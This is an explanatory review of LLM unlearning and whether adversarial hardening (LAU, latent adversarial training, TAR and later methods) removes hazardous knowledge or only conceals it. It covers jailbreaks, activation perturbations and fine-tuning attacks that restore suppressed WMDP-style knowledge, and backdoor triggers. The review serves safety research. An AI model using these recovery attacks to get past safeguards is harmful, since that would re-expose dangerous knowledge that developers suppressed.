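# Does adversarial hardening of unlearning remove knowledge or conceal it?

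## What unlearning is and what adversarial hardening adds

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A large language model picks up many things from its training text that its developers don't want it to contain, such as private details of living people, passages of copyrighted books, and laboratory methods that would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Retraining on a cleaned copy of the text would remove them, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to edit the weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

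The demand for unlearning came first from privacy and copyright. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection law and the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over training data. Safety is the newer motive, and much of the work on hardening starts from it.

Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove often comes back when somebody rewords the question, disturbs the model's internals or trains the model a little further. Adversarial hardening is meant to prevent this. The developer adds an attacker to the unlearning process, in practice an optimisation routine that searches for ways to bring the knowledge back, and trains the model to defeat it. The model can learn to defeat the attacker either by losing the knowledge or by blocking the particular attacks it met in training. These outcomes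 look the same on the usual tests, and researchers disagree about which of them hardening produces.

### Why refusal is not enough

Developers usually guard against misuse with refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can still elicit the full answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning on the grounds that even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model lacks. The proposal is mainly meant for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and can run unlearning as the last step before serving the model, after any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that a customer has ordered.

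The risk is greater with open-weight models because anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer.

Some uses of unlearning may not require removal. Ren and colleagues suggest that compliance with data protection law may call for strong guarantees that the knowledge is gone, while a filter on harmful topics may need only to suppress the output. Suppression is reasonable for a closed model, provided it withstands whatever users try. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts that remain, and that much hazardous knowledge also has good uses. Even perfect removal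 would therefore ensure only that the chosen knowledge is no longer in the weights, not that the model is safe.

### Forget set, retain set and WMDP

Every unlearning method starts from a forget set, which holds the content to remove, and a retain set, which holds data on which the model's performance should stay the same. In the simplest version of the problem, each training document belongs to one of the two sets, and the ideal result is the model that a developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the training documents that touch on a topic such as virology, so both sets are samples.

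The most common benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than weapon recipes, and their writers removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. The questions are not used in unlearning. The forget set consists of research papers for biology and GitHub documents for cybersecurity, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also assembled retain sets on ordinary biology and computing, but found that unlearning worked better when the retained text was quite unlike the forgotten text, because training on similar text restored the knowledge.

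A model's WMDP score is the share of questions on which it gives the correct letter the highest probability. Guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They are more cautious about a high score, since a model may know individual facts without being able to combine them. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

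However, it is a proxy for answering questions, which is behaviour. *GROM* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, describes WMDP as a test of capability suppression rather than of the removal of memorised text. The target accuracy should also be the score of a model that had never read the forget set, whatever that turns out to be. Such a model could still use general knowledge to rule out some silly options, so it would score somewhat above 25%, which is roughly the accuracy that *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and many others treat as ideal.

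### Three basic objectives

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text it reads; gradient ascent runs the process backwards on the forget set. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$. The method then minimises

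$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

the average log-probability of the forget text. This quantity has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced the method's worst failing to that fact. On a passage that the model already finds wildly improbable, the gradient is as large as ever, so the weights keep moving, and before long the model produces gibberish on every subject. They call this catastrophic collapse. The usual remedy is a second term, the retain loss, which rewards ordinary performance on the retain set or penalises any drift from the original model's outputs there. Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set goes by the name of gradient difference.

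Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a repair, comes from a way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answers and puts the forget text in their place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

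Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of a passage's new probability to its old one. Both $r$ and the weight start at 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the weight drops to about 0.02 once the passage's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, so the passage then hardly changes the model. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, Zhang and colleagues report the first reasonable results in forgetting half of the data or more.

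RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output alone and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Li and colleagues pick a layer and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed throughout. On forget text they push the activations at that layer towards a scaled-up copy of $\mathbf{u}$, and on retain text they hold the activations close to what they were:

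$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{orig}}(t)\big\|^2.$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model under training, $M_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, $D_r$ is the retain set, $c$ sets the size of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. The later layers then receive activations they cannot use. On Zephyr, RMU without any hardening cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy did fall sharply in introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the target.

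Researchers doubted early on that RMU removes anything. Because it changes the weights of only three layers, Li and colleagues themselves wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Ren and colleagues class RMU among the methods that aim to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO among those that aim to remove it. These labels describe only a method's aim, so they leave open whether gradient ascent succeeds in removing knowledge.

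### The hardened objective

All three objectives ask the model to fail on forget text as written. Hardening asks it to fail on forget text while something is helping it to succeed. In symbols, with the log-probability of the forget text as the thing to suppress:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\, \log \pi_\theta^{\,a}(y \mid x)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

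$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks available to the attacker, and $\pi_\theta^{\,a}$ is the model's probability under attack $a$. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the attack that makes the forgotten answer most likely, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep the answer unlikely even under that attack. The last term is the retain loss from before, with $\lambda$ setting how much ordinary performance counts. If the only option in $\mathcal{A}$ is to leave the model unchanged, the formula reduces to gradient ascent with a retain term. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker can choose a different attack for each passage. If a single attack had to be used for all passages, such as a new set of weights, the maximum would be outside the average.

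Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, present a version of this with the sign reversed. They attack the model's activations directly because there are too many possible prompts to search and discrete tokens are awkward to optimise, but any hostile prompt must act by shifting the activations. The attack is a latent perturbation, a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\kappa$ that they add at one layer. In each round of training, a fixed number of gradient steps finds a $\delta$ that brings the forgotten answer back. With that $\delta$ still in place, an ordinary training step then changes the weights to make the answer unlikely again. They apply this method to gradient ascent and to NPO.

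*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which only push the model away from the behaviour its developers want, from targeted ones, which push it towards a specific unwanted output. The paper uses targeted attacks and perturbs several layers at once, each with its own bound. *AGT^AO* (2026) still trains the weights against latent perturbations, but it starts the attack only after a warm-up, because attacks during the early, unstable phase make the gradients swing.

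Training only approximates the inner maximum, using a handful of gradient steps to find a strong attack. It does not guarantee resistance to a stronger attack that the search missed. The formula also covers only attacks in $\mathcal{A}$. Weights that no longer hold the knowledge would score well, but so would weights that hold it behind a block that no attack in $\mathcal{A}$ can get past, and the objective does not favor either.

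### What an attack may change

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the part of the system that the attacker alters. Prompt attacks change only the input, by rewording the question, adding an optimised string of tokens, or disguising it as something else. Any user of a chat service can mount one. Activation attacks perturb the network's activations as it runs, which requires a copy of the weights. Weight attacks change the weights themselves, usually by fine-tuning and sometimes by pruning (deleting weights). They also require a copy of the weights, unless a provider lets customers fine-tune its model.

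No test can cover every possible prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more twenty-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a search finds is only a lower bound on the model's worst possible behaviour.

An attack class also needs a size limit, such as a maximum number of tokens, a maximum perturbation, or a set number of training steps on specified data. Without a limit, a successful attack proves nothing, because unlimited fine-tuning on virology papers will teach virology to any model, and a large enough perturbation can force out any answer. Che and colleagues guard against forced answers by using universal attacks, which are optimised to work across all questions and so cannot simply spell out the answer to one. A held-out attack comes from a class that the developer used neither to train the defence nor to tune it, and the debate over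 removal and concealment depends mostly on results from these attacks.

### Removal and concealment

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ between the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, and the true answer, $Y$, must be zero, which means the weights contain no information about the answer.

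This is the right idea, but it is hard to measure directly, and Deeb and Roger restrict it to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. It is more workable to compare the unlearned model with a never-trained control, which is a comparable model trained without the forget set. The control has the same general knowledge and ability to guess, so attacking it shows how much the attack itself supplies. Knowledge is removed if no attack recovers more from the unlearned model than from the control. It is concealed if the attacks used in training fail but some other attack recovers more from the unlearned model than from the control.

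Concealment is easier to establish than removal. One held-out attack is enough to show concealment if it succeeds on the unlearned model and fails on a control model trained without the knowledge. Removal means that no attack would succeed, so even many failed attacks can only make it more likely. Controls are scarce because each one requires training a model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues are an exception. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models both on full data and on data without the biology in question.

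Low accuracy on the forget questions cannot show whether unlearning removed knowledge or concealed it. A model may score near 25% because the knowledge is gone, because it is intact but scrambled on its way to the output, because the model has learned to rank a wrong letter first, or because the model has broken down and picks letters at random. In Che and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, a model unlearned by gradient difference, without hardening, scored 25% on the biology questions, and one hardened against simulated fine-tuning by a method called TAR scored 28%. After the strongest activation or weight attack on each, they scored 67% and 36%, a difference that could not have been predicted from their scores before the attacks. The scores after the attacks do not show that TAR removed the knowledge, because the tests had no control model that had never been trained on it and both models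 had lost much of their fluency.

### The recovery ratio

To compare attacks across models with different starting scores, one needs a common scale. The recovery ratio is the share of the original above-chance accuracy that an attack restores:

$$\text{recovery ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

Suppose chance is 25%, the original model scores 64%, and the unlearned model scores 60% after an attack. The ratio is (60 − 25)/(64 − 25), or 35/39, about 90%, which suggests that nearly all the knowledge was still there.

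Now suppose that a never-trained control reaches 35% under the same attack. A model can then score 10 of the 35 points above chance without ever having held the knowledge. The attack may have taught the control something, or general knowledge may produce better answers than blind guessing. The remaining 25 points, from 35% to 60%, are evidence of retained knowledge. If the control had also reached 60%, the same ratio of 90% would not have been evidence of retained knowledge.

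The control also helps distinguish recovered knowledge from general repair. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a case in which fine-tuning raised accuracy by partly repairing a model that unlearning had badly damaged, without restoring the targeted knowledge. The ratio alone would make this look like recovery, but a repaired model that lacks the knowledge should score about as high as the control and no higher.

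Published figures do not always use this scale. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting chance from either. If the original model in the invented example stayed at 64% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 60/64, or 94%, and a model that was purely guessing would still score 39%. Deeb and Roger's headline figure of 88%, for unhardened methods, is on this more generous scale. They evaluate on splits of 157 questions, where an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about four points, so a 25-point gap over a control is far outside the noise, but a five-point gap is not.

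## The case that hardening moves a model towards removal

Supporters of hardening argue that it does more than block the attacks used in training. An attacker who changes a model's activations directly can produce internal states that no known prompt produces. If the forgotten answer stays unlikely in all of those states, there are few ways the model could still hold the knowledge in usable form. Most of the early evidence comes from three methods from 2024. Latent Adversarial Unlearning (LAU) and targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) train against perturbations to the activations, and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains against simulated fine-tuning.

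### How one perturbation can stand in for many prompts

Write $h(x)$ for the activations that a question $x$ produces at some layer. If training has fully succeeded, the forgotten answer stays unlikely at $h(x)+\delta$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\kappa$. Now take a rewording $x'$ that nobody has written yet. Its activations are

$$h(x') = h(x) + \big(h(x') - h(x)\big).$$

If the difference in brackets has length at most $\kappa$, it is one of the perturbations the model already withstands. The later layers receive only the activations, so they produce the same output whether those activations came from a perturbation or a rewording.

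This only works under some conditions. The shift has to fit within $\kappa$, and translating a question into another language may move the activations much further than changing a few words does. Training also has to find the worst perturbation, and a few gradient steps may not find it. Finally, two prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so the subtraction only roughly describes what happens when an attacker adds text to a question.

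Sheshadri and colleagues give a related reason for attacking activations. Models represent concepts more abstractly in activations than in text, so an attack there can target the concept itself rather than one way of asking about it. The researchers hypothesise that training against such attacks helps remove the neural circuitry behind the unwanted behaviour.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), which introduces a later hardened method, gives the most specific account of how hardening could lead to removal. Its hypothesis is that ordinary unlearning only makes the harmful circuits dormant. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output, and a dormant circuit has no effect, so further unlearning doesn't change it. If an attacker reactivates the circuit, it affects the output again, and the next training step can dismantle it. On this view, the attacker is useful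 mainly for locating the knowledge.

The MUDMAN hypothesis concerns attackers that fine-tune a copy of the model, but it should apply equally to a perturbation that brings the answer back. *AGT^AO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The perturbations in its training had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with concepts from the forget set and were nearly unrelated to concepts from the retain set.

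### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

Yuan and colleagues first attacked unhardened models. They used NPO to unlearn a different target, such as Stephen King, from each of ten copies of Llama-3-8B. They then ran an automated search for strings of tokens that would bring the answers back when added to a question. The strings recovered the knowledge on 55.2% of the questions, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model and had to tune them on the original model.

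LAU, their defence, is the latent training introduced earlier. Its attack stage takes six gradient steps on a perturbation at layer 4, and its defence stage then updates the weights against that perturbation. Applied to gradient ascent, this gives AdvGA. Applied to NPO, it gives AdvNPO, which in the notation used above minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\pi_\theta^{\,\delta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

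AdvNPO differs from NPO only in the numerator, which is now the answer's probability under attack. Plain NPO's updates shrink once a passage has become unlikely, whereas AdvNPO's stay large until the passage is unlikely even when the perturbation raises its probability.

The main test was RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge that scores answers by their word overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 100. On Llama-3-8B, the score on forgotten topics fell from 76.9 in the original model to 40.3 with NPO and 15.5 with AdvNPO. On neighbouring facts, which the model should keep, it fell from 87.6 to 75.1 and then to 63.3. (If the target is J.K. Rowling, the names of Harry Potter's best friends are a neighbouring fact.)

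The improvement in unlearning effectiveness "by over 53.5%" claimed in the abstract is the relative fall in the forget score from NPO to AdvNPO, its hardened version, not the share of knowledge removed. In the example above, the score fell by 61.5%, from 40.3 to 15.5. The loss of "less than 11.6%" in neighbouring knowledge is also measured relative to NPO, so it leaves out the damage NPO had already done. Measured from the original model, AdvNPO lost 28% of the neighbouring score.

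Neither headline figure is a bound. Across three versions of AdvNPO on two Llama models, the improvement ranged from 50.0% to 61.5% and the loss of neighbouring knowledge from 7.8% to 15.7%. AdvGA did worse, with improvements between 9.0% and 42.4%. Its 42.4% improvement came with a 41.3% loss of neighbouring knowledge, so the extra forgetting was hardly selective.

The results on unseen prompts are better evidence for the covering argument. RWKU includes hand-written adversarial questions, which LAU did not train on. Hardening cut the score on these from 35.3 to 12.0, a relative fall about as large as on plain questions. Yuan and colleagues also ran their automated attack against the hardened models, giving the attacker the test questions in advance. The attack raised the unhardened models' scores nearly twice as much as it raised the hardened models' scores. Latent training therefore reduced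 leakage under a class of attack it had not trained on, but did not eliminate it.

Two other results fit the argument less well. A small random perturbation improved forgetting even without a search for the worst one, and too many search steps made forgetting worse. If the benefit came only from defeating the worst perturbation, a stronger search should have helped.

The other comes from MUSE, a benchmark on which the models had to forget news articles. One of its metrics is how easily an outsider can tell that a model was trained on the articles, compared with a model retrained without them. Zero is ideal, and the original model scored −99.8%. The three versions of AdvNPO scored between −82.2% and −95.5%. Plain NPO without a retain term scored −25.4%, though that model had also lost most of its other knowledge. Detecting that a model was trained on a text isn't the same as extracting the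 text's facts, but these hardened models were still far from matching a model that was never trained on the articles.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to several existing methods. They usually perturb four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt tokens. In unlearning, the attacker's target is the forget text. With RMU, they got the best results by attacking the activations just before the layer that RMU scrambles.

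In their first unlearning test, they tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They measured how familiar the model seemed with the books when they asked in Spanish, used jailbreak prompts, or put summaries and passages from the books into the prompt. None of these prompts appeared in training. Familiarity under jailbreaks was 0.463 in the original model, 0.066 after unhardened unlearning and 0.034 after hardened unlearning. With summaries in the prompt, it was 0.116 after unhardened unlearning and 0.039 after hardened unlearning. Hardening lowered familiarity each time, but unhardened unlearning had already eliminated most of it, so hardening could lower it only a little further.

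A separate experiment on backdoors supports the covering argument more strongly. A backdoor is a secret trigger phrase that makes a model behave harmfully. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors and trained them to behave well without using the triggers. On one of them, ordinary preference training left an average safety score of −8.7 when the trigger was present, but the same training with latent attacks raised it to 2.7. The perturbations had substituted for a phrase that was never part of the training. However, a harmful habit set off by one phrase may be easier to remove than a body of knowledge that a model can use in many ways.

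The test for hazardous knowledge used the WMDP questions and Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 62.5% in biology. Gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and its hardened version lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing. Each model was then retrained briefly on just two examples from the forget set. This is an attack on the weights, a class of attack that the latent training never used.

| Method | Biology score after retraining on two examples | Recovery ratio |
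|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 101% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 81% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 67% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 48% |

Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the unlearning was not hardened and 59.9% when it was, averaged over both methods and both subjects, biology and cybersecurity. The improvement is modest, and it is uncertain because each figure in the table is a mean of three training runs and the standard errors for the two RMU models, 5.8 and 7.4 points, are about as large as the difference between them. Two documents can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so most of the knowledge that came back must still have been in the weights. This is as true of the hardened gradient-ascent model as of the unhardened one.

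### TAR and simulated fine-tuning

An attacker with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model instead of looking for a clever prompt. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) therefore train against weight attacks. They assume an attacker who can fine-tune the model for about 500 steps but has far less compute than training a new one would take. Prompt attacks are outside their threat model.

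TAR has two phases. The first applies an unhardened safeguard, which pushes the activations on forget text towards random vectors. The second runs for 750 rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. The method measures how well the attacked model predicts other forget text at several points along the way, works out how to make those predictions worse, and applies that change to the weights from before the attack. With $a(\theta)$ for the weights after attack $a$, the objective is

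$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The method replaces the inner maximum with an average over a sample of attacks. Calculating exactly how the starting weights influence all 64 steps would take too much compute, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift, $a(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$, and ignores how $\Delta$ depends on $\theta$.

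The choice of the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the correct text as unlikely as possible after the attack. The model met this objective by disrupting only the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Rewarding high entropy instead, meaning predictions spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

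They tested the finished models with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the WMDP questions, with RMU as the unhardened comparison. Accuracy after attack is averaged over all the attacks.

| Subject | Original | RMU before attack | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
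|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biology, the recovery ratio is 88% for RMU and 22% for TAR. The adversarial phase is responsible for most of this difference, since accuracy after attack was 61.6% with the first phase alone. But TAR also lowered accuracy on general subjects by an average of 10.6 points.

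The test attacks varied the data, the optimiser and many other settings, and they ran far longer than the attacks in training. But all of them were fine-tuning, so few count as held-out attacks in the sense used here. Tamirisa and colleagues also added a training attack that fine-tunes first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, because attacks that combine the two had broken earlier versions. Such attacks brought biology accuracy back to 58.7% when training left out this attack, but only to 29.7% when training included it. This proves, as they say, that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also shows how much the protection depends on which attacks the developer thought of. TAR held up less reliably against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and was not among the training attacks.

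A low score after the attack is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because a broken model will fail biology questions whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low, the attacked model also does badly on general subjects. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to prevent misuse.

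The attacker's training loss suggests the same. In a 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the loss never fell below 7, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 1,100 equally likely tokens. A model that knew English but no virology would start well below that and improve with training. TAR seems to have made the model hard to train on this subject, which is different from making it ignorant. The effect is at least fairly specific, since fine-tuning on economics texts raised economics scores by five points, while hazardous biology scores rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Independent testers have since found TAR vulnerable to both prompts and longer fine-tuning.

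### Hardened methods since 2024

*Unlearning Imperative* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that most robust unlearning methods still use adversarial training. Later work has mainly aimed to reduce the computation it requires and the damage it causes.

One way to save computation is to replace TAR's simulated fine-tuning with a single bounded change to the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) does this by combining NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small hostile nudge:

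$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\epsilon)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ its maximum size. After relearning attacks on WMDP, the model unlearned with plain NPO nearly regained the original model's performance, while the hardened version recovered less. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the method matches TAR's robustness with a small fraction of the compute.

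*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* keeps the fine-tuned attacker and reports better results than TAR, while allowing general accuracy to fall by no more than one percentage point. AGT^AO, which builds on the latent methods, lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 25.3%, slightly below the 26.4% of its latent adversarial baseline, and left general accuracy intact.

Other researchers have moved away from training against an attacker. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, found to their surprise that a simple constraint on the weights did better than their own adversarial formulations and required less computation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is fragile because most methods change only the main directions of variation in a model's activations,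 and further training easily reverses those changes. Its method changes the minor directions instead.

Hardening still has drawbacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that each adversarial method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and that methods able to withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### From robustness to removal

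The developers of the 2024 methods mostly claim robustness. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR makes attacks harder but that attackers can eventually get around it. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that latent training removes circuitry. Yuan and colleagues say that knowledge was removed from their models, but they measured how well the models resisted questions and attacks.

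Li, Zhang and colleagues later went further, claiming that AGT^AO achieves "fundamental erasure" because their models relearn slowly and don't recover the knowledge when compressed to four bits. Their experiments on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, are a better test because they include a model that never saw the forgotten biographies. One measure compares that model's answers on the forget set with the unlearned model's, and a score of zero means that a statistical test can't tell them apart. The score was −31.6 without the adversarial part of the method and −9.4 with it. This is probably the most direct evidence that hardening moves a model towards removal.

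However, −9.4 is a clear difference, and another measure suggests where it comes from. On an index of how closely a model reproduces the forgotten text, the original model scored 0.91, the never-trained model 0.29 and the hardened model 0.01. A model that had simply lost the biographies should score about 0.29, because it would still make plausible guesses, but the hardened model avoids even those. Li, Zhang and colleagues also count its fluent refusals to answer questions about a forgotten author as confirmation of erasure. But a model that reliably refuses questions about one author while answering questions about others must still recognise that author.

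*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) makes the same inference from slow relearning about an unhardened method, treating low accuracy after five rounds of retraining as a sign of complete unlearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that relearning speed is a poor guide by constructing cases in which a model holds no information about the excluded data, yet a single step of fine-tuning restores the performance. TAR suggests that some models can also be made to relearn slowly while keeping the knowledge. A model that relearns at the same rate as its never-trained control would be evidence of removal. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly that result for the Harry Potter books, but it uses an architecture built for unlearning from the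 start and no adversarial hardening.

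## The case that hardening trains concealment

The hardened objective doesn't distinguish erased knowledge from blocked knowledge, so which one results depends on the training process. The argument for concealment is that training from a pretrained model tends to stop at the first good solution near its starting point, and blocking access to knowledge usually takes a smaller change to the weights than erasing it.

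### A gate in front of a hundred facts

A toy model shows how this could happen. It stores 100 facts, each with strength $w_i = 3$, behind one shared gate. The gate has a setting $s$, which is one of the model's weights, and an attacker can add a push $d$. The model outputs fact $i$ with strength

$$y_i = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } s + d > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the original model, $s$ is 1, so the gate is open and the model answers every question. Plain unlearning lowers $s$ to −1, so the model answers none, but an attack of size 2 raises $s + d$ to 1 and restores all 100 facts at full strength.

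Suppose the developer hardens the model against attacks of up to size 2, and training moves $s$ to −3, although −2 would be just enough. The old attack now raises $s + d$ only to −1, so the gate stays shut, but an attack of size 4 still opens it. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, bypasses the gate and still detects every fact at strength 3.

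Training could instead have set all 100 strengths to zero, and then no attack would recover anything and a probe would find nothing. But the objective covers only attacks of up to size 2, and on those, shifting the gate and erasing the facts both score perfectly. Shifting the gate from −1 to −3 moves the weights by 2, while erasing the facts moves them by $\sqrt{100 \times 3^2} = 30$.

Gradient descent doesn't compare distances, but in this example it heads for the nearer solution anyway. To see why, replace the hard switch with a smooth one, $g(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let training minimise the total output $L = \sum_i w_i\, g(s+d)$ under the worst allowed attack, $d = 2$. The gradients are

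$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = g(1-g)\sum_i w_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = g.$$

All 100 facts contribute to the gradient on the gate, but only a fact's own output contributes to the gradient on its strength. At $s = -1$, the gradient on the gate is about 59 and the gradient on each fact's strength is about 0.73, so each step moves the gate about 80 times as far as any one fact's strength. By the time $s$ reaches −3, each fact's strength has fallen only from 3 to about 2.99.

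The toy model is a problem for the MUDMAN hypothesis that reactivating dormant circuits lets training dismantle them. The attack reactivates the facts and training starts to weaken them, but the gate closes long before they are gone. As it closes, $g$ falls towards zero, and so does the gradient on the facts.

### Thin wrappers over intact capabilities

A real network has no single gate, but fine-tuning can produce something similar. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly which capabilities each model had. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count several letters, including *a* and *b*, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a model could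 get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

When the original training had included few questions about *b*, the model kept its old ability to count *a* and added a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. If the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to remove the wrapper and restore the counting of *a*. With a larger learning rate, probes found less of the old ability left.

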